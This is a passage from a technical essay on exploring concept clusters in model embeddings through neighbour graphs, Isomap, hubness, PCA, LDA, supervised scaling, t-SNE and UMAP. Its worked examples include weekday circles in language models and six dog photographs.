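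With k = 2, A is one of D's two nearest neighbours, but D is not one of A's, so the graph would split again if the rule required links to be mutual. *ClusterGraph* (Dłotko, Gurnari and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a neighbour graph may split: k is too low for the number of samples, or the samples come from separate regions, in which case the graph can remain split even for large k. Six photographs are too few to tell which reason applies here.

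Isomap, a method for drawing data on a plane, uses these routes to measure distance. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. Build the neighbour graph.
2. Find the length of the shortest route between every pair of samples.
3. Place the samples so that the distances between them match the route lengths as closely as possible, a technique called multidimensional scaling.

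Routes are used because the straight line between two samples may leave the region where the data lie. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021) describes a route through the graph as a noisy, discrete version of a continuous path along that region. Dłotko and colleagues cite a theorem that bounds the error of this approximation, but the bound depends on the shape of the region and on how densely the samples cover it.

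### Seven weekdays on a ring

Suppose a model represents each day of the week by one vector, and the seven vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. This is an idealised version of the rings found in real language models. Every day is at distance 1 from the centroid, so ranking the days by their distance from it produces a seven-way tie.

The distance is 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 between neighbouring days, 1.56 between days two steps apart, and 1.95 between days three steps apart. A chain from Monday can go to Tuesday or Sunday, which are equally close. It then continues around the circle in the same direction and lists the week in order, forwards or backwards.

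But the chain doesn't show that the week is a loop. If it runs from Monday to Sunday, those two days are also 0.87 apart, but the analyst has to check the distance from the end back to the start to find this out. A spanning tree has the same defect. It can't contain loops, so it leaves out one of the seven links and puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends of a line. A neighbour graph with k = 2 keeps all seven links and shows the loop.

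Loops can cause trouble for Isomap too. According to *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007), Isomap fails to find the true dimension of data on a circle. One coordinate is enough to give a position on a circle, but the distance from any point, measured around the circle, grows until halfway round and then shrinks, and no straight line can reproduce that pattern.

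### Samples or a straight line

Another way to get from one embedding, a, to another, b, is to follow the straight line between them. The midpoint, (a + b)/2, may not correspond to any possible input.

On the weekday ring, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. The closest days to it, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are apart. In the neighbour graph, the path from Monday to Thursday goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. It is longer than the straight line (2.60 against 1.95), but every stop on it is a day.

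A similar problem arises when the members don't form a ring. Of the 1,000 normally distributed members with 768 coordinates considered earlier, the closest to the centroid was about 25.4 away. Any two members lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centroid, so their midpoint is typically only about 27.7/√2 ≈ 19.6 from it, where there are no members.

Steering experiments, in which researchers alter a model's activations and observe the effect on its output, suggest that the difference between a curved path and a straight one also affects the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations along a curve fitted to the weekdays shifted the answer probabilities smoothly from one day to the next, while moving them along a straight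 line made the probabilities jump between non-adjacent days.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a comparable result for numbers. Moving activations halfway in a straight line from the centroid for a mean of 300 to the centroid for a mean of 700 shifted the model's predictions to around 500 but spread them far too widely. Following the curve through the intermediate centroids kept the spread about right.

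Both studies followed fitted curves, not chains of individual samples. They support the idea that straight lines can leave the region a model normally uses. A path through real samples stays in that region at each sample, though a long step between samples may still cross an empty region.

### Shortcuts and hubs

Suppose we add an eighth sample, perhaps the vector for "someday", at the exact centre of the weekday ring. It is 1 away from every day. With k = 3, each day's nearest neighbours are the two adjacent days and "someday". The shortest route from Monday to Thursday now runs through "someday" and skips Tuesday and Wednesday, with a length of 2.00 instead of 2.60. The routes between all seven pairs of days that are three steps apart shorten in the same way.

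A shortcut is a link or sample that connects distant parts of a curved region. *Topological Stability* (2019) points out that one shortcut can alter many of the distances Isomap uses and produce a drastically different layout. A larger k makes shortcuts more likely, while a smaller k makes the graph more likely to split.

Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, look for suspicious links by comparing the surroundings of their two ends. For a link between x and y, they compute a curvature

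κ(x, y) = 1 − W.

The other neighbours of x are paired with those of y so that the average number of links between paired samples is as small as possible, and W is that average. κ is 1 if x and y share all their other neighbours, and −2 if those neighbours are connected only through the link between x and y.

In the dog graph with k = 2, D's other neighbours are E and F, and A's are B and C. Getting from E or F to B or C takes three links, so the A–D link has a curvature of κ = 1 − 3 = −2. Every other link has a curvature of 0 or 1. Saidi and colleagues multiply the length of each link by a factor that is 1 at κ = 1, 2 at κ = 0, and grows without limit as κ approaches −2. This makes the route from F to C infinitely long. That is an improvement if the A–D link is noise but a mistake if dogs on snow and dogs on grass really form one continuous group, and the curvature that identifies the bottleneck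 can't determine which is true.

"Someday" is a shortcut and also a hub, a sample that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that hubs are a regular feature of high-dimensional data. They drew 10,000 random points and counted how many lists of five nearest neighbours each one appeared in. In three dimensions no point appeared in many more than ten lists, but in 100 dimensions some appeared in hundreds. The average is always five lists per point, so many other points, called antihubs, appeared in few or none.

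In high dimensions, a sample slightly closer to the centre of the data can become a hub, a near neighbour of many other samples. When vectors measured from that centre are nearly perpendicular, the squared distance between x and y is about ‖x‖² + ‖y‖², so a sample with a smaller norm is slightly closer to almost everything. Because all the distances are similar, this small difference is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists. In 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tended to be close to the centres of clusters. The samples at the top of a similarity ranking are therefore often the ones that too many paths pass through.

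Modern embeddings have hubs too. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured them in four image encoders and one audio encoder, again using five neighbours. Without hubs, fewer than 1% of samples should be antihubs. The mildest image case was DINOv2 on ImageNet, where 10% were antihubs and the most popular 1% of images appeared in neighbour lists 4.4 times as often as average. Its successor, DINOv3, had 20% to 26% antihubs, depending on the dataset. These figures describe whole datasets, so a single concept cluster may be better or worse.

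Scaling all vectors to length 1 helped only partly, reducing the average share of antihubs from 20% to 12%. A better remedy replaces each distance with

d(x, y) / √(μₓμᵧ),

where μₓ is the average distance from x to its own nearest neighbours. Repeating this correction until the averages were nearly equal brought the share of antihubs close to zero. It may also hide something real, however. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that some hubs in language models are common words that are often reasonable guesses for the next word. Before correcting for a hub, it is worth looking at what it is.

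### Published uses

Few published studies appear to interpret a model by walking through a concept cluster, and greedy chains seem especially rare. Most related work uses trees or routes to calculate something and doesn't show the samples along the way. For example, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares models by building a spanning tree for each from the same samples. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) draws a tree for people to read, but its nodes are axes of the embedding space instead of samples.

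The closest published match to the weekday example is in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which averaged a language model's activations for each day and looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven averages. The tour followed the calendar in every fitted case. There are 360 possible tours, so this is unlikely to be luck. A chain through individual sentences might visit dozens of Mondays before reaching a Tuesday, and averaging avoids this.

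In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) linked words in a passage whenever the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeded a threshold, then counted the links between two unrelated words. Where a route existed, it averaged fewer than six links, which Sayeedi takes as evidence that language models organise text into a "small world". The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, no pair had a route at 0.85, but 48.5% did at 0.75. The paper also gives two very different figures for that layer at 0.81, 7.5% and 92.4%, so its conclusions need independent confirmation.

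Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give the most convincing example of using neighbour paths in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They took GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part related to years, and built a neighbour graph with k = 10, the smallest value that kept it connected. They then ranked the activations by the length of the shortest path from the average for 1900. The Spearman correlation between this ranking and calendar order was above 0.99.

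The route lengths also showed that recent years were farther apart than earlier ones, which the order alone would not reveal. The lengths fitted a scale based on log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99; 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. Modell and colleagues chose that scale after seeing that an evenly spaced one didn't fit, so the logarithm is more a plausible description than a confirmed prediction.

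They warn that shortcuts can cause enormous errors in route lengths and that analysts often have to remove links by hand. This is manageable when the concept is years, because everyone knows the correct order and a bad link is easy to spot. For a concept such as emotions, they note, it is hard even to propose a suitable measure of distance, and an analyst would have much less information for deciding which links to remove.

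## Projecting a cluster onto a flat plane

A projection shows every member of a cluster at once, so the analyst doesn't need a central point or a starting sample. But it has to reduce a vector of 768 numbers to two coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear way to choose those coordinates, and it doesn't use labels.

### How PCA finds its plane

PCA takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average c from every vector, which centres the cloud on the origin.
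2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − c)(xᵢ − c)ᵀ. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u of length 1 with Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along u. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first component, the next is the second, and so on.
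4. Plot each sample at u₁·(xᵢ − c) on one axis and u₂·(xᵢ − c) on the other.

The share of variance kept is (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d). No other flat plane keeps more.

Such a projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two samples that are far apart on the plane are at least that far apart in the embedding. Two that nearly touch on the plane may still be far apart in the embedding.

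The result depends heavily on which samples go into the first two steps. If an analyst fits PCA to a whole photograph collection, the first component might separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and the cluster of dog photographs would take up only a small part of the plot. Fitting PCA to the dog photographs alone removes what they have in common and uses both axes for the differences between them. The axes of the two plots mean different things, so positions in one can't be compared with positions in the other.

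### Six dogs on a plane

The three coordinates of the six dog photographs already average zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. Their variances are 14, 1 and 0.33. The first component is about (0.998, −0.051, −0.036), which lies almost along the first coordinate axis, and it keeps 92% of the variance. The first two components together keep 98%.

| Image | Ground | First component | Second component | Third component (not plotted) |
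|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | snow | −2.03 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| B | snow | −3.10 | 1.85 | −0.04 |
| C | snow | −4.94 | −1.25 | −0.23 |
| D | grass | 1.03 | 0.09 | −0.96 |
| E | grass | 3.05 | −0.85 | 0.08 |
| F | grass | 5.99 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The snow images are on the left and the grass images on the right, a split that ranking by distance from the centroid did not show.

But A and D differ by 2 in their third coordinate, and that difference almost vanishes on the plane, so their distance falls from 3.61 to 3.08. The distance between A and C, both on snow, falls only from 3.32 to 3.11, which leaves A closer to D, a dog on grass, than to C. The minimum spanning tree also changes. Before the projection, its longest link was A–D, and cutting it separated snow from grass. On the plane, the longest link is E–F, at 3.16, and cutting it only isolates F.

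All of this comes from losing 2% of the variance. That figure is a share of the squared distance summed over all the samples, and doesn't measure how important the lost information is. If the third coordinate recorded whether a dog was wearing a harness, the plot would not show it, even if the harness was all the reader cared about.

Fitting PCA to the three snow images alone gives a first component of about (0.72, 0.68, 0.11). The second coordinate, which had little weight before, now has nearly as much as the first.

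### Directions inside one cluster

Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, fit PCA to one small cluster at a time. They start from a single photograph and look for others that share one of its themes.

Their method first collects the photograph's neighbours, meaning all images above some threshold of cosine similarity. (The paper gives the threshold as one standard deviation in one place and a quarter of that in another.) Each neighbour probably shares something with the starting photograph, but different neighbours may share different things. To isolate one theme, the researchers take each neighbour in turn, compute its similarity to the others, and fit the resulting histogram with two bell curves:

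π₁N(μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂N(μ₂, σ₂²), where π₁ + π₂ = 1.

Two well-separated curves suggest that some images share a theme with this neighbour and the rest don't. With μ₁ as the higher average, the gap is

(μ₁ − σ₁) − (μ₂ + σ₂).

The method picks the neighbour with the largest gap, as long as both curves cover enough images and the starting photograph belongs to the higher one. The images that very probably belong to the higher curve become the concept cluster.

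The researchers then run PCA on this cluster, keep the fewest components that together explain at least 25% of the variance, project the starting photograph onto them, and retrieve the images closest to the result. To find a second theme, they subtract these components from the 10% of the dataset that best matches the first theme and repeat the process.

A threshold of 25% is reasonable here, though much lower than the 98% for the six dogs, because image embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and the aim is to discard variation that the cluster's members don't share. Nizan and colleagues chose the threshold by trial, as a compromise between relevance and variety.

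One cluster contains photographs of dogs jumping for frisbees. The height of the jump changes along the first principal component, the breed along the second, and the distance from the camera along the third. A similarity ranking of the same photographs would mix all three. The labels for the components are the researchers' interpretations of a few images each. PCA components are always perpendicular and uncorrelated, but real properties need not be. If small breeds jumped higher, the first component would probably combine height and breed, and a viewer might notice only the height.

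The researchers compared their method with k-means and with an ordinary similarity search, using a large collection of attractive images called LAION-Aesthetics:

| Score | Similarity search | K-means | Concept Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Diversity within a concept | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Diversity between concepts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

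The last row is the most convincing. Its score is half of one minus the cosine, so the average cosine between a concept and the most similar other concept fell from 0.98 with similarity search to 0.70. The row for diversity within a concept is much weaker evidence, because it measures the share of variance in the leading components, which would stay the same if all the differences between images shrank a hundredfold. A higher value means that the images differ in fewer directions, not that they differ more.

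Thirty-two people also judged 21 sets of images that the method had retrieved for seven photographs. In 95% of cases they saw a shared concept in the set. In 79% they found that concept at least partly present in the starting photograph, compared with 33% for a random photograph and 41% for a search that matched objects. The 33% is a baseline for how readily people find a connection. The participants were not asked whether the frisbee directions mean height, breed and distance.

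### Circles in the second and third components

Most PCA plots show the first two components. The best-known plots in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) show later ones.

Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders, which tend to split a curved concept among many dictionary directions. Directions for neighbouring parts of the curve are similar, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should reunite the pieces. Bhalla and colleagues also recommend studying such directions in groups. For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, a larger language model, they linked each of 65,536 directions to its two most similar ones, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

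They then rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster S at a time,

x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over the directions j in S,

where dⱼ is a direction and zⱼ its coefficient. Inputs that activated none of the directions dropped out. The rebuilt vectors contain little about the rest of the sentence, so PCA has fewer unrelated differences to pick up. The researchers plotted successive pairs of components: first and second, second and third, and so on.

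In one GPT-2 cluster, the second and third components show the seven days of the week on a circle in calendar order. Another cluster shows the months in the same way, and a third shows the years of the twentieth century in order. The first component mostly reflects how strongly the cluster responds, so the full shape is more like a cone, and a plot of the first two components would show it from the side. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

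A two-dimensional picture may just combine two unrelated one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues devised a test for each way this could happen. The first looks for a rotation of the axes that makes the two coordinates, a and b, independent of each other, as latitude and longitude roughly are. The separability index is

S = min over rotations of I(a; b),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. A low S means that the picture splits into two independent features.

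The second test looks for features that are never active together. Such features form a cross, with many samples along each arm. The mixture index is the largest share of samples that fits into a narrow band around some line:

M = max over v, k of P(|v·f + k| < ε√E[(v·f + k)²]).

Here f is a sample's position on the plane, v and k define the line, and ε is 0.1. A ring should have a high S and a low M.

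The weekday cluster ranked 9th of GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by S(1 − M), averaged over pairs of components. The years ranked 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the two indices moved the months down to 105th. The indices help researchers decide which plots to look at first, but they don't identify concepts. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether the other high-scoring clusters had a meaning they had missed or no meaning.

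### Changing the day by moving it around the circle

Engels and colleagues gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use these circles. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles too.

The researchers reduced the activations for the day's name to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to each day's position on a unit circle. They moved the activation from one day's position to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a problem about the other day. When they tried positions all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

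The plane that Engels and colleagues found by clustering dictionary directions worked nearly as well as the one fitted directly to the weekday problems. They measured success as the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so more negative is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the clustered plane gave −2.01 and the fitted plane −2.58. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the clustered plane gave −2.32, but the fitted plane failed, giving 0.03.

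Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by adding in base 10, rather than by rotating one step around the circle for each day or month added. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made it answer "14", or occasionally "114".

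The weekday and month circles appear in the activations at the name of the day or month. At the end of the question, where the model computes the sum, the answer emerges by layer 18, but no reliable circle of days or months appears until layers 22 to 25. Projecting the layer-18 activations onto other planes reveals circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which match decimal arithmetic rather than the cycle of the week or year.

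Engels and colleagues studied different models, so the two results don't strictly conflict. They could also both hold within one model, because the circle can represent which day the question mentions while the model does the addition elsewhere. Someone who plotted only the weekday plane would have missed the addition.

### The spaces between the days

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted them towards Tuesday.

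*Spokes, not a Ring* tested this idea with sentences such as "It was 9:00 on Monday" in Llama-3.1-8B. The first component varied mostly with the hour, and the second and third formed the weekday plane. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) was outside that plane. Changing the hour moved a day by at most 6.3° within the plane, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

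Pushing an activation halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane, along the direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours. The gaps between days on the plot therefore don't seem to represent hours. The study also qualifies the earlier finding that answers change smoothly as an activation moves along a fitted weekday curve. The change was smooth when researchers altered a layer close to the output, but happened in steps when they altered layer 2.

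Natural text gives a messier plot that could easily mislead. The study projected 32,799 web excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, onto the weekday plane. Points for the same day were scattered over about 0.65 of the circle's radius, so neighbouring days seemed to merge. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct groups. Most of the apparent blending came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. PCA's usual first step, subtracting one average from the whole sample, can't correct for this shift.

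### Why PCA so often draws circles

Circles can come from the statistics of ordinary text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February appear together more often than January and August.

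Suppose a matrix records these co-occurrences for all pairs of months, after correcting for how common each month is. If its entries depend only on the distance around the year, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors from the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix. The principal components of a month at angle θ are then

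(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …),

and when a₁ is the largest amplitude, the first two components form a circle.

For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, the components are also waves of increasing frequency. The first rises from one end to the other and the second reverses direction halfway, so plotting one against the other produces an arch. An arch in a PCA plot therefore doesn't prove that the years differ in any property besides their order.

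Removing every sentence that mentioned two months didn't destroy the circle, provided the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues explain that many other words also vary with the season, so they still provide the information needed to form the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one between musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

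Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained a month circle without a neural network. They split Wikipedia text into chunks, recorded which months each chunk mentioned, and applied PCA to those records. A month circle in a language model may therefore come from the text, whether or not the model uses it. GPT-2 fits this explanation, since it has the circles but fails at the sums.

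Prieto and colleagues contrast such circles with those in small networks trained on modular addition. The two kinds can look the same on a plot, but the modular addition training data contain no correlations that the network could pick up. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions in one of these networks left its accuracy at 94%, while removing just those directions reduced it to 3%.

### Planes chosen for a purpose

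PCA shows the largest differences, which may not be the ones an analyst wants to see. If u is a unit vector along an unwanted direction, replacing every embedding x with x − (x·u)u removes that direction.

For the six dogs, suppose the analyst already knows about the difference between snow and grass and removes the first coordinate, which captures it. The second coordinate now accounts for 75% of the remaining variance and the third for 25%. The difference between A and D, nearly invisible before, now defines an axis of the new plot. But C and E, which are 8 apart in the embedding, land on the same point.

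Labels offer another way to choose an axis. The simplest runs from the average of one labelled group to the average of another. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes the spread within groups into account. It chooses the direction w that maximises

wᵀBw / wᵀWw,

where B is the covariance between groups and W the covariance within them. A direction with great variance scores badly if the variance has nothing to do with the groups.

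In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used LDA to remove the effect of distractors such as word length. They expected pairs such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern to form parallelograms or trapezoids, because the step from country to capital should always have the same direction. In an early layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the directions usually differed. The first principal component mostly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. After LDA, with the type of relation as the label, the steps from country to capital lined up far better.

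The improvement suggests that word length had hidden a real regularity. However, LDA is designed to make labelled groups look compact. With many dimensions and few samples, it can neatly separate groups even when the labels are random, so a tidy LDA plot of the samples used to fit it is weak evidence of a real regularity.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let the analyst specify a shape and test it on samples not used in the fitting. The analyst states how far apart any two labels should be. For dates on a circle, this is

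d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)),

where δ is the difference between two dates as a fraction of the year. The method finds the linear projection that best reproduces these distances, then measures the error on the unused samples. Repeating this for a line, a circle, separate clusters and other shapes shows which fits best.

When a prompt gave three people's birthdays and asked who was the oldest, a circle fitted the birthdays best in most of the models, but when the question was who was born in spring, the same birthdays formed clusters. The scores for rival shapes were often so close that the researchers needed hundreds of resampled comparisons to choose between them. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may have several valid arrangements of the same concept, in which case looking for a single best plane would be a mistake.

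### Searching until something looks striking

With enough planes to choose from, an analyst is likely to find an impressive one by chance. An analyst who uses labels to choose the plane hardly needs luck. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map can almost always send seven average vectors, one for each day of the week, to any seven positions on a plane. The same averages could form a perfect circle in calendar order or in alphabetical order.

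Engels and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting their circular map to five principal components and fitting it to dozens of prompts. Their original circles came from PCA, which uses no information about the calendar. But they inspected plots of roughly 500 clusters from GPT-2 and 2,000 from Mistral by eye. If one meaningless cluster in a thousand happened to look like a ring, they would have seen two or three.

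The order of the labels is a good answer to this objection. Twelve points placed in random order around a circle would match the calendar, in either direction, about once in 20 million tries. For seven days the chance is only one in 360, but the days and the months both appeared in order, and in two models. This argument works only if the order is known in advance, so it doesn't apply when someone finds a ring of unfamiliar words and then works out what the order might mean.

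Researchers can also test a plane on data they didn't use to choose it. Engels and colleagues used ordinary text to find a plane for the weekdays in Mistral's activations, then projected activations from weekday arithmetic problems onto it. The days again formed a circle.

Shuffling the labels shows how well a method does when there is nothing to find. Tiblias and colleagues did this for events such as workshops, each labelled with its starting day and its length. A higher score meant a better fit to a flat, two-dimensional layout of those labels. The real labels scored between 2.2 and 2.6 in three models, and the shuffled labels scored about 0.5. The researchers also added noise to the planes they had found, and the model's accuracy fell, in some cases with a subspace of only two dimensions. Noise in randomly chosen subspaces had no detectable effect until those subspaces reached about 100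 dimensions.

Li and colleagues used random controls to test a separate finding, that dictionary directions active in the same documents also tend to be near one another. The real result was 954 standard deviations from the result with shuffled cluster labels and 74 from the result with random directions. Differences that large rule out chance, but they mostly reflect the number of directions and are a poor measure of how cleanly the groups separate.

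A fair control repeats the whole search. An analyst who picked the best of 2,000 plots should compare it with the best of 2,000 plots made from shuffled data, because a typical shuffled plot will nearly always look worse than a hand-picked plot of the real data.

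## Maps that keep neighbours together: t-SNE and UMAP

PCA can only project samples onto a flat plane, and even the best plane distorted some of the distances between the six dogs. t-SNE and UMAP instead place each sample freely on the page, then move the samples until those that are close in the embedding are also close on the page. People usually call the result a map.

Basic t-SNE gives positions only for the samples it was run on, while PCA gives a formula that can also place new ones. An analyst therefore can't check a t-SNE map by projecting new data onto it, which is how Engels and colleagues checked their weekday plane.

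### How t-SNE works

As van der Maaten and Hinton explain in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), the method first turns distances in the embedding into probabilities. It centres a bell curve on each sample xᵢ and computes the probability of drawing xⱼ as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k ≠ i.

The width σᵢ differs from sample to sample. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces it:

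perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

Perplexity is roughly a sample's effective number of neighbours. A sample with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others would have a perplexity of 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50.

With a perplexity of 2, the curve around the dog D gets a width of 1.56. E then has a probability of 77%, A has 18%, and the other three images share the remaining 5%. F is more isolated, so its curve has to be wider, at 2.77. As a result, D has a probability of 25% as a neighbour of F, while F has only 1% as a neighbour of D. t-SNE averages the two directions,

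pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of samples. This ensures that even an outlier has some influence on the map.

The second step computes similarities between positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the page, using a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l.

This curve has a heavy tail, so it falls off slowly at large distances. An earlier version of the method used a bell curve here as well, and its maps were crowded. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle on a page only quadruples its area, so the page has far too little room for all the samples at a moderate distance from any given one.

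The heavy tail makes room by letting these samples move outwards. Ignoring the division by the sum, a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.32 under the bell curve exp(−d²) and 0.33 under the heavy-tailed curve, so close pairs hardly change. A similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 2.1 under the bell curve but 9.9 under the heavy-tailed curve. The wide gaps between groups on a t-SNE map come partly from this choice of curve.

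Finally, t-SNE moves the positions to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

t-SNE puts much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping distant points apart, because the two errors affect the mismatch differently. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which means close neighbours far apart on the map, adds 0.23 to the sum. If the two values are swapped, the pair's own term is −0.02. This second error increases the mismatch only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others.

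The samples start at random positions close to the centre. Each pair then acts as if joined by a spring, which pulls the two samples together if p is larger than q and pushes them apart if p is smaller. For the first 50 rounds, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4, which draws groups into tight clumps that can still move past one another. Different random starts can lead to different maps.

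### How UMAP works

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from topology, but the algorithm builds a weighted neighbour graph, then lays it out on the page.

The graph links each sample to its k nearest neighbours. Let ρᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearest of them. The link from xᵢ to xⱼ gets the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

and the algorithm picks σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If the links in the two directions have weights a and b, the combined weight is a + b − ab.

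For the six dogs with k = 3, this gives both D–E and E–F a weight of 1, although their distances are 2.45 and 3.16. The links A–D and B–C are both 3.61 long, but A–D gets a weight of 0.54 and B–C gets 0.75. B–C gets the higher weight because C has few close neighbours, so B is relatively near to it, whereas A has two images closer than D. UMAP thus measures distance in local units, much as t-SNE does with its varying σᵢ.

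In the layout stage, the similarity between two positions at distance d on the page is

v = 1 / (1 + a·d²ᵇ),

where a and b are now two constants that set the shape of the curve. UMAP minimises

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

over all pairs. The first term is large when linked samples are far apart, and so creates attraction. The second is large when unlinked samples are close together, and creates repulsion. In practice, the algorithm goes through the links repeatedly and selects each with a probability equal to its weight. It pulls the two ends of a selected link together and then pushes one end away from a few randomly drawn samples. The moves become smaller with each round until they stop.

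UMAP is fast because it draws a few random samples instead of comparing all pairs. In McInnes and colleagues' tests on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, it took 87 seconds, compared with 292 for the faster of two t-SNE programs. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same data differ slightly.

### What the settings change

UMAP's number of neighbours (k above) plays a similar role to perplexity in t-SNE. A small value preserves fine detail but tends to break the data into many pieces, while a large value shows the overall shape and averages out the detail. Suppose a cluster contains a distinct subgroup of ten photographs. With 30 neighbours, each of the ten must link to at least 21 photographs outside it, so the subgroup may blend into its surroundings.

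Small values can produce structure that isn't in the data. McInnes and colleagues saw this when they mapped random points from a solid cube using low numbers of neighbours. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) report the same problem in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. Given 500 random points in 100 dimensions, t-SNE drew dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2 but spread the points almost evenly at 30.

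van der Maaten and Hinton describe their method as fairly robust to changes in perplexity. Wattenberg and colleagues disagree, and their simple examples are hard to dismiss. They made three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the difference, but at lower values the groups looked equally spaced. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. No single value is safe for all datasets, and comparing several maps is better than trusting one.

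UMAP's minimum distance affects only the layout, where it sets how closely points can pack together. The algorithm chooses the curve parameters a and b so that v, the similarity between two points in the layout, stays near 1 up to that distance and then falls off exponentially. McInnes and colleagues consider the minimum distance an essentially aesthetic setting. Lowering it makes every group look tighter without changing the embeddings.

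### What to read from the map

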